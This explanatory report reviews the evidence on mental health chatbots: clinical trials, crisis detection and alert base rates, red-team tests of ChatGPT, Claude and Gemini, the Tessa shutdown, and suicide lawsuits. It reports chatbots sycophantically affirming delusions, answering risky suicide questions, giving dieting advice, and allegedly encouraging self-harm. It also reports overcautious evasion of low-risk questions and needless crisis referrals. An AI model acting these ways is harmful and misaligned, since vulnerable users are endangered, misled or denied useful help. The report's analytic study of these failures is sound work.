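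A better reason for caution is that only two of the ten "clinical" trials, Therabot's and a 17-person Woebot trial, recruited people for depression. Most of the others enrolled patients with conditions such as insomnia, diabetes, Parkinson's disease or chronic pain. The 0.64 is therefore weak evidence about people with a depressive disorder, who may be a large share of actual users. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a study in which nearly 49% of people with an ongoing psychological condition had used a chatbot for support.

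Researchers have also run few trials on teenagers. Only two of Sohn and colleagues' 39 trials focused on people under 18, and those two had 57 participants in total.

### Short follow-up

In a trial that ends after four weeks, a temporary lift in mood can look like a lasting benefit. Of the 29 trials in Gong and colleagues' analysis, 11 followed up with participants after treatment, only one of them after more than three months. In the trials with follow-up, the later effect on depression was 0.32, compared with 0.55 at the end of treatment across the whole set. The effect on anxiety was 0.19 and no longer significant. *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a SmarterArticles article on the evidence, reports that Zhong and colleagues found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months.

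Part of that decline may come from differences between the trials that followed participants up and those that did not. The Kai and Mindsurf results are more encouraging because they lasted for months, although the women in the Mindsurf trial could still use the app.

### Developer funding and unpublished results

Companies that sell chatbots have funded, staffed or supplied data for many of the trials. Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot's maker, is one of the 15 people who wrote *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues), which reports a newer trial of a generative program. A developer can favor its product without falsifying anything by choosing a weak comparison, emphasizing the best outcome or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

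None of these meta-analyses compares developer-run trials with independent ones, so the size of this bias is unknown. Companies do publish unflattering results. Limbic reported that its app did no better than a workbook, and Woebot Health's staff helped publish the postpartum trial that found no significant effect on depression.

The evidence on missing trials is somewhat better, but it conflicts. Small trials with poor results seem to be underrepresented in Sohn and colleagues' depression data, while Gong and colleagues found no such gap. Zhang and colleagues estimated that trials with clearly favorable results were about 3.5 times as likely as others to end up in their analysis. Correcting for this bias would normally lower the average effect, but their correction raised it from 0.41 to 0.54. The correction is probably unreliable because it was based on only 14 trials.

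### Unreported harm

Of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues reviewed, 23 reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events. This makes chatbots look safer than the evidence warrants. Careful monitoring in the Therabot trial revealed problems. Staff stepped in 15 times over participants' safety, for example when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

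Even with perfect reporting, the trials could miss rare harms. If none of n users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. The depression trials in Sohn and colleagues' review had 7,401 participants, of whom perhaps half used a chatbot. If every trial had looked for a particular harm and found no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,200. At that rate, the harm would affect nearly 7,000 of the roughly 8.2 million young Americans who have asked a chatbot for mental health advice.

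### Models replaced before publication

Bory (2025) points out in *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* that developers now update models faster than researchers can run trials. Zhang and colleagues' "generative" trials cover a chatbot tested in 2021 and others built on GPT-3.5, so their average partly reflects obsolete technology. Papers also often don't identify what they tested. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies in which 99.3% used closed models without giving enough detail to identify the version.

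Trials of older models could understate or overstate the benefits of newer ones. A newer model may follow a therapy protocol better, or it may flatter users more. Past upgrades have affected symptoms less than one might expect. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between scripted and generative chatbots, although they had only eight generative trials. Safety findings probably go out of date sooner, because a single update can change how a model answers someone in crisis.

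### The 16% figure

In a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry*, Yining Hua and colleagues sorted 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 into three stages: technical tests, pilot studies of whether people will use the chatbot, and tests of whether symptoms improve. Of the studies of language-model chatbots, 16% were in the last stage and 77% were still in early validation. Across all chatbots, 47% of studies tested clinical efficacy. Articles about chatbots often state that only 16% of language-model chatbots, rather than 16% of the studies of them, have undergone clinical testing. SmarterArticles traces that number to the review through a 2026 preprint, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*.

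The 16% is therefore a share of published studies, not of products or users. One chatbot may appear in several studies, and most commercial apps appear in none. SmarterArticles concludes that the share of tested products must be even lower, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted. The figure also covers studies only up to 2024, before the Therabot, Kai and Mindsurf results. A low share is unsurprising for that period, because language-model chatbots were new and technical tests come first.

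### Is no care the fair comparison?

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) says that some purpose-built products have reduced symptoms in studies, but that there is "a lack of high-quality, large-scale clinical trials". It also says that the research methods used to study general-purpose chatbots are too weak for strong conclusions. It advises people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment, though they may be suitable alongside a human therapist.

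The criticism that the trials are too small is partly out of date, since the Kai trial had almost 1,000 participants and the Mindsurf trial almost 2,000. Kuta and colleagues have since tested ChatGPT in a randomized trial, but it was small. Concerns about quality still hold. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence as low for depression and low to very low for anxiety, and the November review gives a similar assessment of the evidence on generative chatbots.

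The usual reply is that many users have no therapist to go back to. More than a third of Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health workers, according to Bory, and one in four adults with mental illness reports unmet treatment needs. In poor countries, fewer than one in ten people with depression or anxiety receive any care, according to World Health Organization figures cited by SmarterArticles. The American Psychological Association lists cost, stigma and a lack of local services among the reasons people turn to chatbots, and says that some young people may have no other safe outlet.

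For people who would otherwise get no care, waitlist trials are close to the right comparison, and chatbot users in those trials do better than people on the waitlist. The argument that a chatbot is better than nothing is therefore a good one for adults with mild or moderate symptoms who use a product like those tested. It is much weaker for someone who is severely ill and confides in an unmonitored general-purpose chatbot, because the trials hardly cover that situation.

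People often have alternatives to a chatbot, such as a CBT workbook like the one that matched Limbic's app. SmarterArticles reports that the median service in England's NHS program for anxiety and depression starts treatment 21 days after referral, and that the real shortages are in children's services and care for severe illness.

The argument that chatbots widen access to care is strongest in the poorest countries, where researchers have run the fewest trials. Only one of Sohn and colleagues' 39 trials was from sub-Saharan Africa. It enrolled health care workers in Malawi, who didn't need to have symptoms to take part.

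## How well do chatbots recognize and handle a crisis?

The clinical trials provide little evidence about how chatbots handle emergencies. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers pose as distressed users and grade the replies. The major chatbots now respond well to most explicit statements about suicide and refuse nearly all direct requests for dangerous information. They are less reliable when a user hints at danger or reveals it gradually, and consumer products rarely bring in another person.

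### From a message to human help

A complete response to a crisis has five steps, although many chatbots stop at the fourth:

1. Software looks for signs of suicide risk, self-harm or another emergency, such as psychosis, in the latest message or the whole conversation.
2. It judges how serious the danger is. Someone who mentions a suicide attempt ten years ago needs a different reply from someone with a plan for tonight.
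3. The chatbot changes its reply, for instance by withholding dangerous information or asking whether the user is safe.
4. It refers the user to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, or to emergency services.
5. The company alerts a person, such as a clinician, a parent or a friend.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ash, Slingshot AI's purpose-built chatbot, handles a crisis. The language model that writes Ash's replies can recognize a crisis and recommend 988 itself. Separately, a classifier checks everything the user writes. Its first stage is fast and designed to miss as little as possible, so it flags many harmless messages. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards the false alarms. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, whatever the chatbot has written.

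Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash from September and December 2025. A language model picked out possible mentions of suicide or self-harm, and clinicians read those the classifier had not flagged. They found 80 real cases the classifier had missed. It had flagged 456 others, so it caught at most 85% of the known cases. But Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases. The other three involved self-harm without suicide risk.

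The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the language model selected. Clinicians found no risk in 264 of those, so a fairer figure is 3 of 536, or 0.56%. Even that is a minimum, because no clinician read the conversations that the model didn't select.

One of these conversations shows why indirect wording is hard to detect. A user had explained a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier didn't react, but the chatbot responded with crisis resources.

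### Why most alarms can be false

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15% are at risk, and a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
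| Alarm | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| No alarm | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies 99% of users correctly, but only one in eight of its alarms is real. Users who aren't at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

A second check, like the one in Ash, reduces false alarms but also discards some real ones. If it keeps 95% of the real alarms and rejects 95% of the false ones, 1,354 real and 499 false alarms remain. Almost three-quarters of the alarms are then real, but the system misses 146 people instead of 75. The right balance depends on what an alarm triggers, because an unnecessary banner is a minor annoyance but an unnecessary police visit can be frightening or dangerous.

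The 0.15% in this example matches an OpenAI estimate. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate.

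*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reports that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026. If the 0.15% still holds, about 1.5 million people a week show such signs. But the estimate depends on an imperfect detector. The one in the table would flag 1.14% of users, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI acknowledges that false positives are a problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. Its figure also leaves out people in danger who never mention it to ChatGPT.

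The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on who uses the product. In the Ash conversations, up to 2.7% involved suicide or self-harm. At that rate, nearly three-quarters of the same detector's alarms would be correct without a second check. By contrast, Graupensperger and colleagues excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts from their two-week pilot study. Their highly sensitive classifier raised alerts about 10 of the 125 participants. Clinicians reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required a phone call. Some of those flagged had mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or relatives, and others had described ordinary conflicts.

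### Judging how serious the danger is

In 2025, researchers at RAND tested whether chatbots become more cautious as questions about suicide become more dangerous. Clinical experts sorted 30 questions by risk, from very low to very high. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, collecting 9,000 replies in total. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. For questions between those extremes, the chatbots' replies matched the experts' ratings poorly.

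RAND tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now obsolete. Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test with three later OpenAI models, which have also been superseded. The table shows how often each model answered directly:

| Experts' risk rating | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% |
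| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 became steadily more cautious as the risk rose. GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. The researchers sent the questions to the models without a system prompt, and ChatGPT's additional safeguards might have stopped some of the answers.

Ash answered none of the high-risk questions directly, but it also answered only 5% of the very-low-risk ones. The paper's summary treats direct answers as "harmful content", which can't be right for questions that experts rated very low risk. A person who asks a factual question about suicide prevention and gets an evasive reply may ask elsewhere.

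Chatbots also misjudge people's level of risk. In a study by Lauderdale and colleagues, described in the same review, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the risk in fictional or anonymized cases of veterans.

As a group, the chatbots underrated the most urgent cases and overrated the least urgent, compared with mental health professionals. GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every veteran, which would overwhelm hospitals and lead staff to ignore its advice.

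Recognizing a good reply may be easier for chatbots than judging a person's risk. In another RAND study, *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025), three chatbots rated possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts. A lower score means closer agreement with specialists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals, according to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*. ChatGPT-4o scored 45.7, about the same as counselors with master's degrees, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, about the same as untrained school staff. All three rated replies more generously than the specialists did.

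That generosity matters because developers increasingly use language models to grade chatbots. A detailed scoring guide seems to help. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians used one called VERA-MH to rate simulated conversations. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and the ratings from a language model using the same guide usually matched theirs.

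### Indirect wording, delusions and stigma

The best-known test of unsafe replies comes from Stanford and three other universities.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. They sent the messages to GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models, sometimes after part of a real therapy transcript. GPT-4o then classified each reply as appropriate or not, and its classifications closely matched those of two human raters on a sample of 100.

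Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time, while every model scored below 80%. The models handled mania well and replied appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. Five commercial therapy chatbots averaged around 50%, but that figure is imprecise because each was tested on only ten messages.

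Some failures came from indirect wording. In one message, the user mentioned a recent loss and then asked a factual question that, in that context, suggested suicidal intent. Several chatbots expressed sympathy and answered the question. The failures on delusions look more like sycophancy. When a user stated an obviously false belief, the chatbots invited them to say more without correcting it.

Moore and colleagues gave the models instructions based on clinical guidelines, which greatly improved the scores. People who used the same models without such instructions would probably have got worse replies.

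In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the models for stigma. They described 72 fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, and asked questions such as whether the model would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Neither did so for people with ordinary troubles. Because a chatbot doesn't actually work with or live near anyone, these answers are weak evidence of how it would treat a user. Stigmatizing answers about facts are more worrying. For example, the largest Llama model almost always predicted that a person with schizophrenia would be violent.

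### Risk that builds up over a conversation

Suppose a user mentions poor sleep, says an hour later that their family would manage without them, and the next day asks how to find a new home for a dog. Together these messages could be signs of a suicide plan, even though each is unremarkable on its own.

For the report *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI in November 2025. The testers posed as teenagers with various conditions, 13 in all. All four chatbots usually responded well to a single explicit statement about suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations, they missed signs, followed tangents or dropped the subject when the tester denied having a problem. Gemini responded enthusiastically when a tester who had already described symptoms of psychosis claimed to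 see the future. Claude was better at connecting scattered signs and harder to distract, but it mistook one tester's signs of an eating disorder for a digestive problem.

The nonprofit rated all four an unacceptable risk for teenagers' mental health support. It attributed the failures partly to chatbots processing each message somewhat independently. But a generative chatbot normally receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so the models probably gave the earlier signs too little weight.

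Conversation length alone may not be the problem. In Moore and colleagues' test, models did slightly better when first given part of a real therapy transcript, possibly because the therapist's replies set a good example. In an ordinary long chat, the model instead has its own agreeable replies to imitate.

### The effect of OpenAI's changes

In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged some of these weaknesses. The company said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, and that harmful content sometimes got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before they reply, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

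A month later, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. It compared the August and October versions on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations and measured how often the replies met its standards:

| Subject | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% |

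OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the error rate in ordinary use should be much lower. In real conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its standards became 65% less common. It didn't publish the rate before or after, so the number of remaining failures is unknown.

MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that MIT researchers also found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians working with OpenAI. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so no model could satisfy all of them every time.

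In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. They are meant only for serious risks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies rose by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread across several conversations. The company again gave no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

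The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A false note could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious in a later conversation, although OpenAI found no loss of quality in everyday chats.

### Referrals in a current product

The most recent large test covers ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and safeguards that OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026. Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT the same 390 mental health messages before and after the launch, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the messages called for a referral. The table shows how often the replies to those messages included one:

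| Reply included | July–August 2026 | August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| A specific type of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis line, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For messages about suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT named a crisis line 88% of the time before the launch and 77% after it. It gave some kind of referral 88% of the time in both periods, below the nonprofit's 95% threshold. Mentions of a crisis line fell from 63% to 3% for depression, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also recommended crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed them. Teenagers who see such referrals too often may start to ignore them.

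Before the launch, nearly all replies to the 201 messages also included a question, often to check whether the user was safe, but only 13% did afterwards. A clinician would normally ask about safety, because the answer determines how urgent the situation is.

The teen features may not have caused these changes, since OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds. The results are also less alarming than the nonprofit's overall rating of "unacceptable" suggests, since its reviewers found much of the clinical content sound and ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm or restrictive eating. Stamatis and colleagues argue that counting mentions of crisis lines can mislead, because someone discussing past suicidal thoughts may need a thoughtful conversation more than a phone number. This is a fair objection to using the 23% to measure safety, but it hardly excuses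 a missing referral when psychiatrists had judged one necessary.

### Alerts and the people who answer them

A referral relies on the user to contact a service, while an alert notifies someone else. An alert can therefore help a person who won't seek help, but someone must be available to respond.

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* describes tests of five purpose-built products between January and April 2026. Two of them, Alongside and Sonar, work through schools and have staff who respond to emergencies. When testers simulated a crisis, a person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. In Sonar, human coaches write to the students and AI only assists them. Alongside uses a chatbot and alerts school staff when it detects danger. But Alongside labeled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counselor who relied on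 the label could have missed it.

Wysa's consumer app had no such staff, and testers could leave its suicide crisis pathway by denying the danger once. Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, told Education Week (2026) that the nonprofit had tested the free adult app, not the version for young people. However, Wysa's terms allowed people as young as 13 to use the adult app. Aggarwal also said that the app was not a crisis service and that the company had fixed a problem with retrieving users' safety plans.

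Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) discloses that the institute that ran the 2026 tests receives some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates. The institute says it controls its own findings.

ChatGPT can alert parents who have linked their account to their child's. A nonprofit's testers, posing as teenagers, created more than a dozen new linked accounts and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. Accounts with weeks of such conversations produced four alerts, one of which, before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, arrived three days after the first serious disclosure. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. This explains some of the failures, but the nonprofit says it had linked other accounts for longer.

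OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative as a contact. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case. If they agree the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that asks them to check in and leaves out details of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. The human check should prevent many false alarms, but an hour is a long time in an emergency, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives.

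Staffing is difficult because even a small share of users can generate a huge number of alarms. With 1 billion weekly users, the detector in the base-rate example would raise 11.4 million alarms a week, and reading them at five minutes each would take almost 24,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI needs far fewer for Trusted Contact, because only some users sign up and the company can reserve human review for the most serious cases. Even so, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team reviewing ChatGPT messages can't keep up. A company can shorten the queue by raising the threshold for an alarm, but then the software will miss more people who need help.

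## What harm has been recorded in real use?

Tests with simulated users show how a chatbot might reply in a crisis, but not whether anyone was harmed. Four kinds of evidence involve real users, and each can prove different things.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from users, journalists or clinicians | That a chatbot gave a certain reply, or that someone came to harm after using one | How often this happens, or whether the chatbot caused the harm |
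| Court filings | What the plaintiffs allege and how the company answers | Whether the allegations are true, unless a court rules on them |
| Surveys of users | How many respondents report good or bad experiences | Cause, or the experiences of people who died or were too ill to answer |
| Systematic reviews | What researchers have studied, and with what methods | Anything the original studies didn't measure |

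### The Tessa case

In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, took down a chatbot called Tessa because it gave dieting advice to people who asked about eating disorders. The public AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 545. The fullest account is WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023).

Tessa began as a scripted chatbot. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built it with NEDA's funding. According to Wired's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023), Tessa delivered Body Positive, a CBT-based program meant to prevent eating disorders rather than treat them. The team wrote every reply in advance because it thought AI wasn't ready for these users. The television station KSHB reported that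 two small studies found that Tessa reduced concerns about weight but had a limited ability to understand people.

Cass (formerly X2AI), the maker of Tess, ran the software. In 2022 it upgraded its systems and added what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used a generative model, so Tessa could now give answers that nobody on the original team had written, and the program people were using was no longer the one described in the two studies.

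The first known complaint came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organization. Tessa had advised her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the advice soon disappeared. Rauws says this reply was prewritten, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team didn't write it. According to Rauws, NEDA reported another unsuitable answer in early 2023, this time from the generative feature. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said she didn't know which event he meant.

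On March 31, 2023, Thompson told volunteers that NEDA would close its helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and move toward the chatbot Tessa. She later said that the two decisions were separate and that NEDA hadn't meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon recommended a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. NEDA first dismissed her complaint in a statement it later deleted, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA disabled Tessa within 24 hours of receiving her screenshots.

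NEDA and Cass disagree about who knew of the change. Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered it. Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who had helped design Tessa, apparently didn't know about the change, because she was still describing Tessa as limited to set responses when Fortune (2023) covered the story. If Rauws is right about the second complaint, NEDA had seen a bad generated answer before Maxwell's, though it may not have understood where the answer came from.

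The screenshots are good evidence that Tessa gave advice eating disorder specialists consider dangerous. They don't show that anyone became ill, since the people who published them were mostly professionals testing the program. Patients may have received similar advice without reporting it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida filed a federal lawsuit against Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide. She alleged that his extensive and intimate conversations with the service's chatbots had led to his death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). She also sued Google and the startup's two founders. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. In May 2025,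 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground at such an early stage.

In January 2026, before a jury had heard Garcia's case, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle it, along with other suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The companies didn't disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

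Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney. In its announcement, the company mentioned legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds", but Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs. The lawsuits may therefore have been only part of the reason for the filing.

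### Raine v. OpenAI and related suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself and told him how. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. Their claims include wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn.

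In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, argued that he had broken its terms of use, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That count, even if accurate, doesn't settle the case, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give dangerous replies.

In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others, a move OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused all 12 suits until a trial judge took over. In the motion that led to the order, lawyers for several other plaintiffs blamed design choices such as a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability. In December 2026 the families were still fighting in San Francisco over whether OpenAI can be held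 legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026).

One of the grouped suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The executor of her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop the federal case.

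In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that also represents the Raines, filed four more suits with other lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the group expects these suits to join the San Francisco proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week. One of the four private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's ChatGPT sessions, and that the chatbot led him to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer.

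These lawsuits can reveal a long record of what a real person wrote and what the chatbot replied, which researchers rarely see. But each side quotes the passages that help its case. A full transcript, together with medical records and testimony, would be much better evidence than the excerpts in a complaint.

### Twenty-two harms and few measurements

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest review of research on these harms. It covers 119 papers, selected from 3,137 records. Because it is a scoping review, it maps what researchers have studied without pooling results or grading the quality of the papers. It also leaves out papers that focus on benefits, and its searches ended in November 2025.

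| Subject | Papers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Argument and commentary, with no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 papers graded replies to test messages |
| Reliance on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Mixed, including three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 papers compared use and symptoms at a single point in time |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Six papers of theory and one test of replies |

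The review's list of 22 harms comes entirely from the 32 papers in the first row. It ranges from suicide and psychosis to "chatbot oversupply", the worry that people will have too many chatbots to choose from. Thirteen papers mention data security, 12 mention false information and nine mention people in severe or high-risk states. These counts reflect scholars' concerns and don't measure how often each harm occurs. Diel and colleagues call this part of the literature speculative.

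The papers on mental health support show that chatbots sometimes give bad replies. Users may ignore these replies or act on them, and the reviewers found no research on whether such replies cause harm. Only two of the 29 papers examined conversations between patients and chatbots. The one survey in this group suggested that regular users rarely encounter harmful content.

The review's strongest causal evidence comes from experiments on thinking, in which people who had handed a task to a chatbot did worse on later tasks. This finding matters for schoolwork but provides little evidence about depression or suicide.

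### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

A delusion is a false belief that persists despite evidence against it. Researchers have proposed that a sycophantic chatbot could strengthen a delusion through a feedback loop. A user mentions a suspicion, perhaps that a neighbor is sending coded signals, and the chatbot treats it as plausible. The user takes this as outside confirmation and writes back with more certainty and detail. Those messages stay in the conversation, and sometimes in the chatbot's memory, so the next reply builds on them.

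Controlled tests show that chatbots can do their part in this loop, but it is harder to establish whether the loop makes real people ill. Health records offer some of the best evidence so far. Researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found cases in which chatbot use seemed to have made delusions worse, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026). They also found possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Clinicians wrote these notes during treatment, so the notes are less selective than news stories or lawsuits. But clinicians can only record chatbot use that comes up, so the number of cases can't show how common such harm is, even among these patients.

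Psychosis could also lead to heavy chatbot use, rather than the reverse. Diel and colleagues note that people in a first episode of psychosis often search online early on about their unusual experiences. Someone who is already becoming ill may now take the same questions to a chatbot, and the chat log would then show the delusion growing whether or not the chatbot contributed. Lost sleep can also worsen psychosis, so when someone talks to a chatbot all night, it is hard to separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the lost sleep.

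Case reports can't distinguish between these explanations. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 review of 35 sources, looked for symptoms that were "temporally associated" with chatbot use, meaning that one followed the other. Chatbots may plausibly worsen delusions in some people already prone to them. There is much less evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

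OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to a Wired report cited in the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*. With a billion weekly users, that would be 700,000 people. But schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of people worldwide, so a service this large would have many users with psychosis even if it never harmed anyone.

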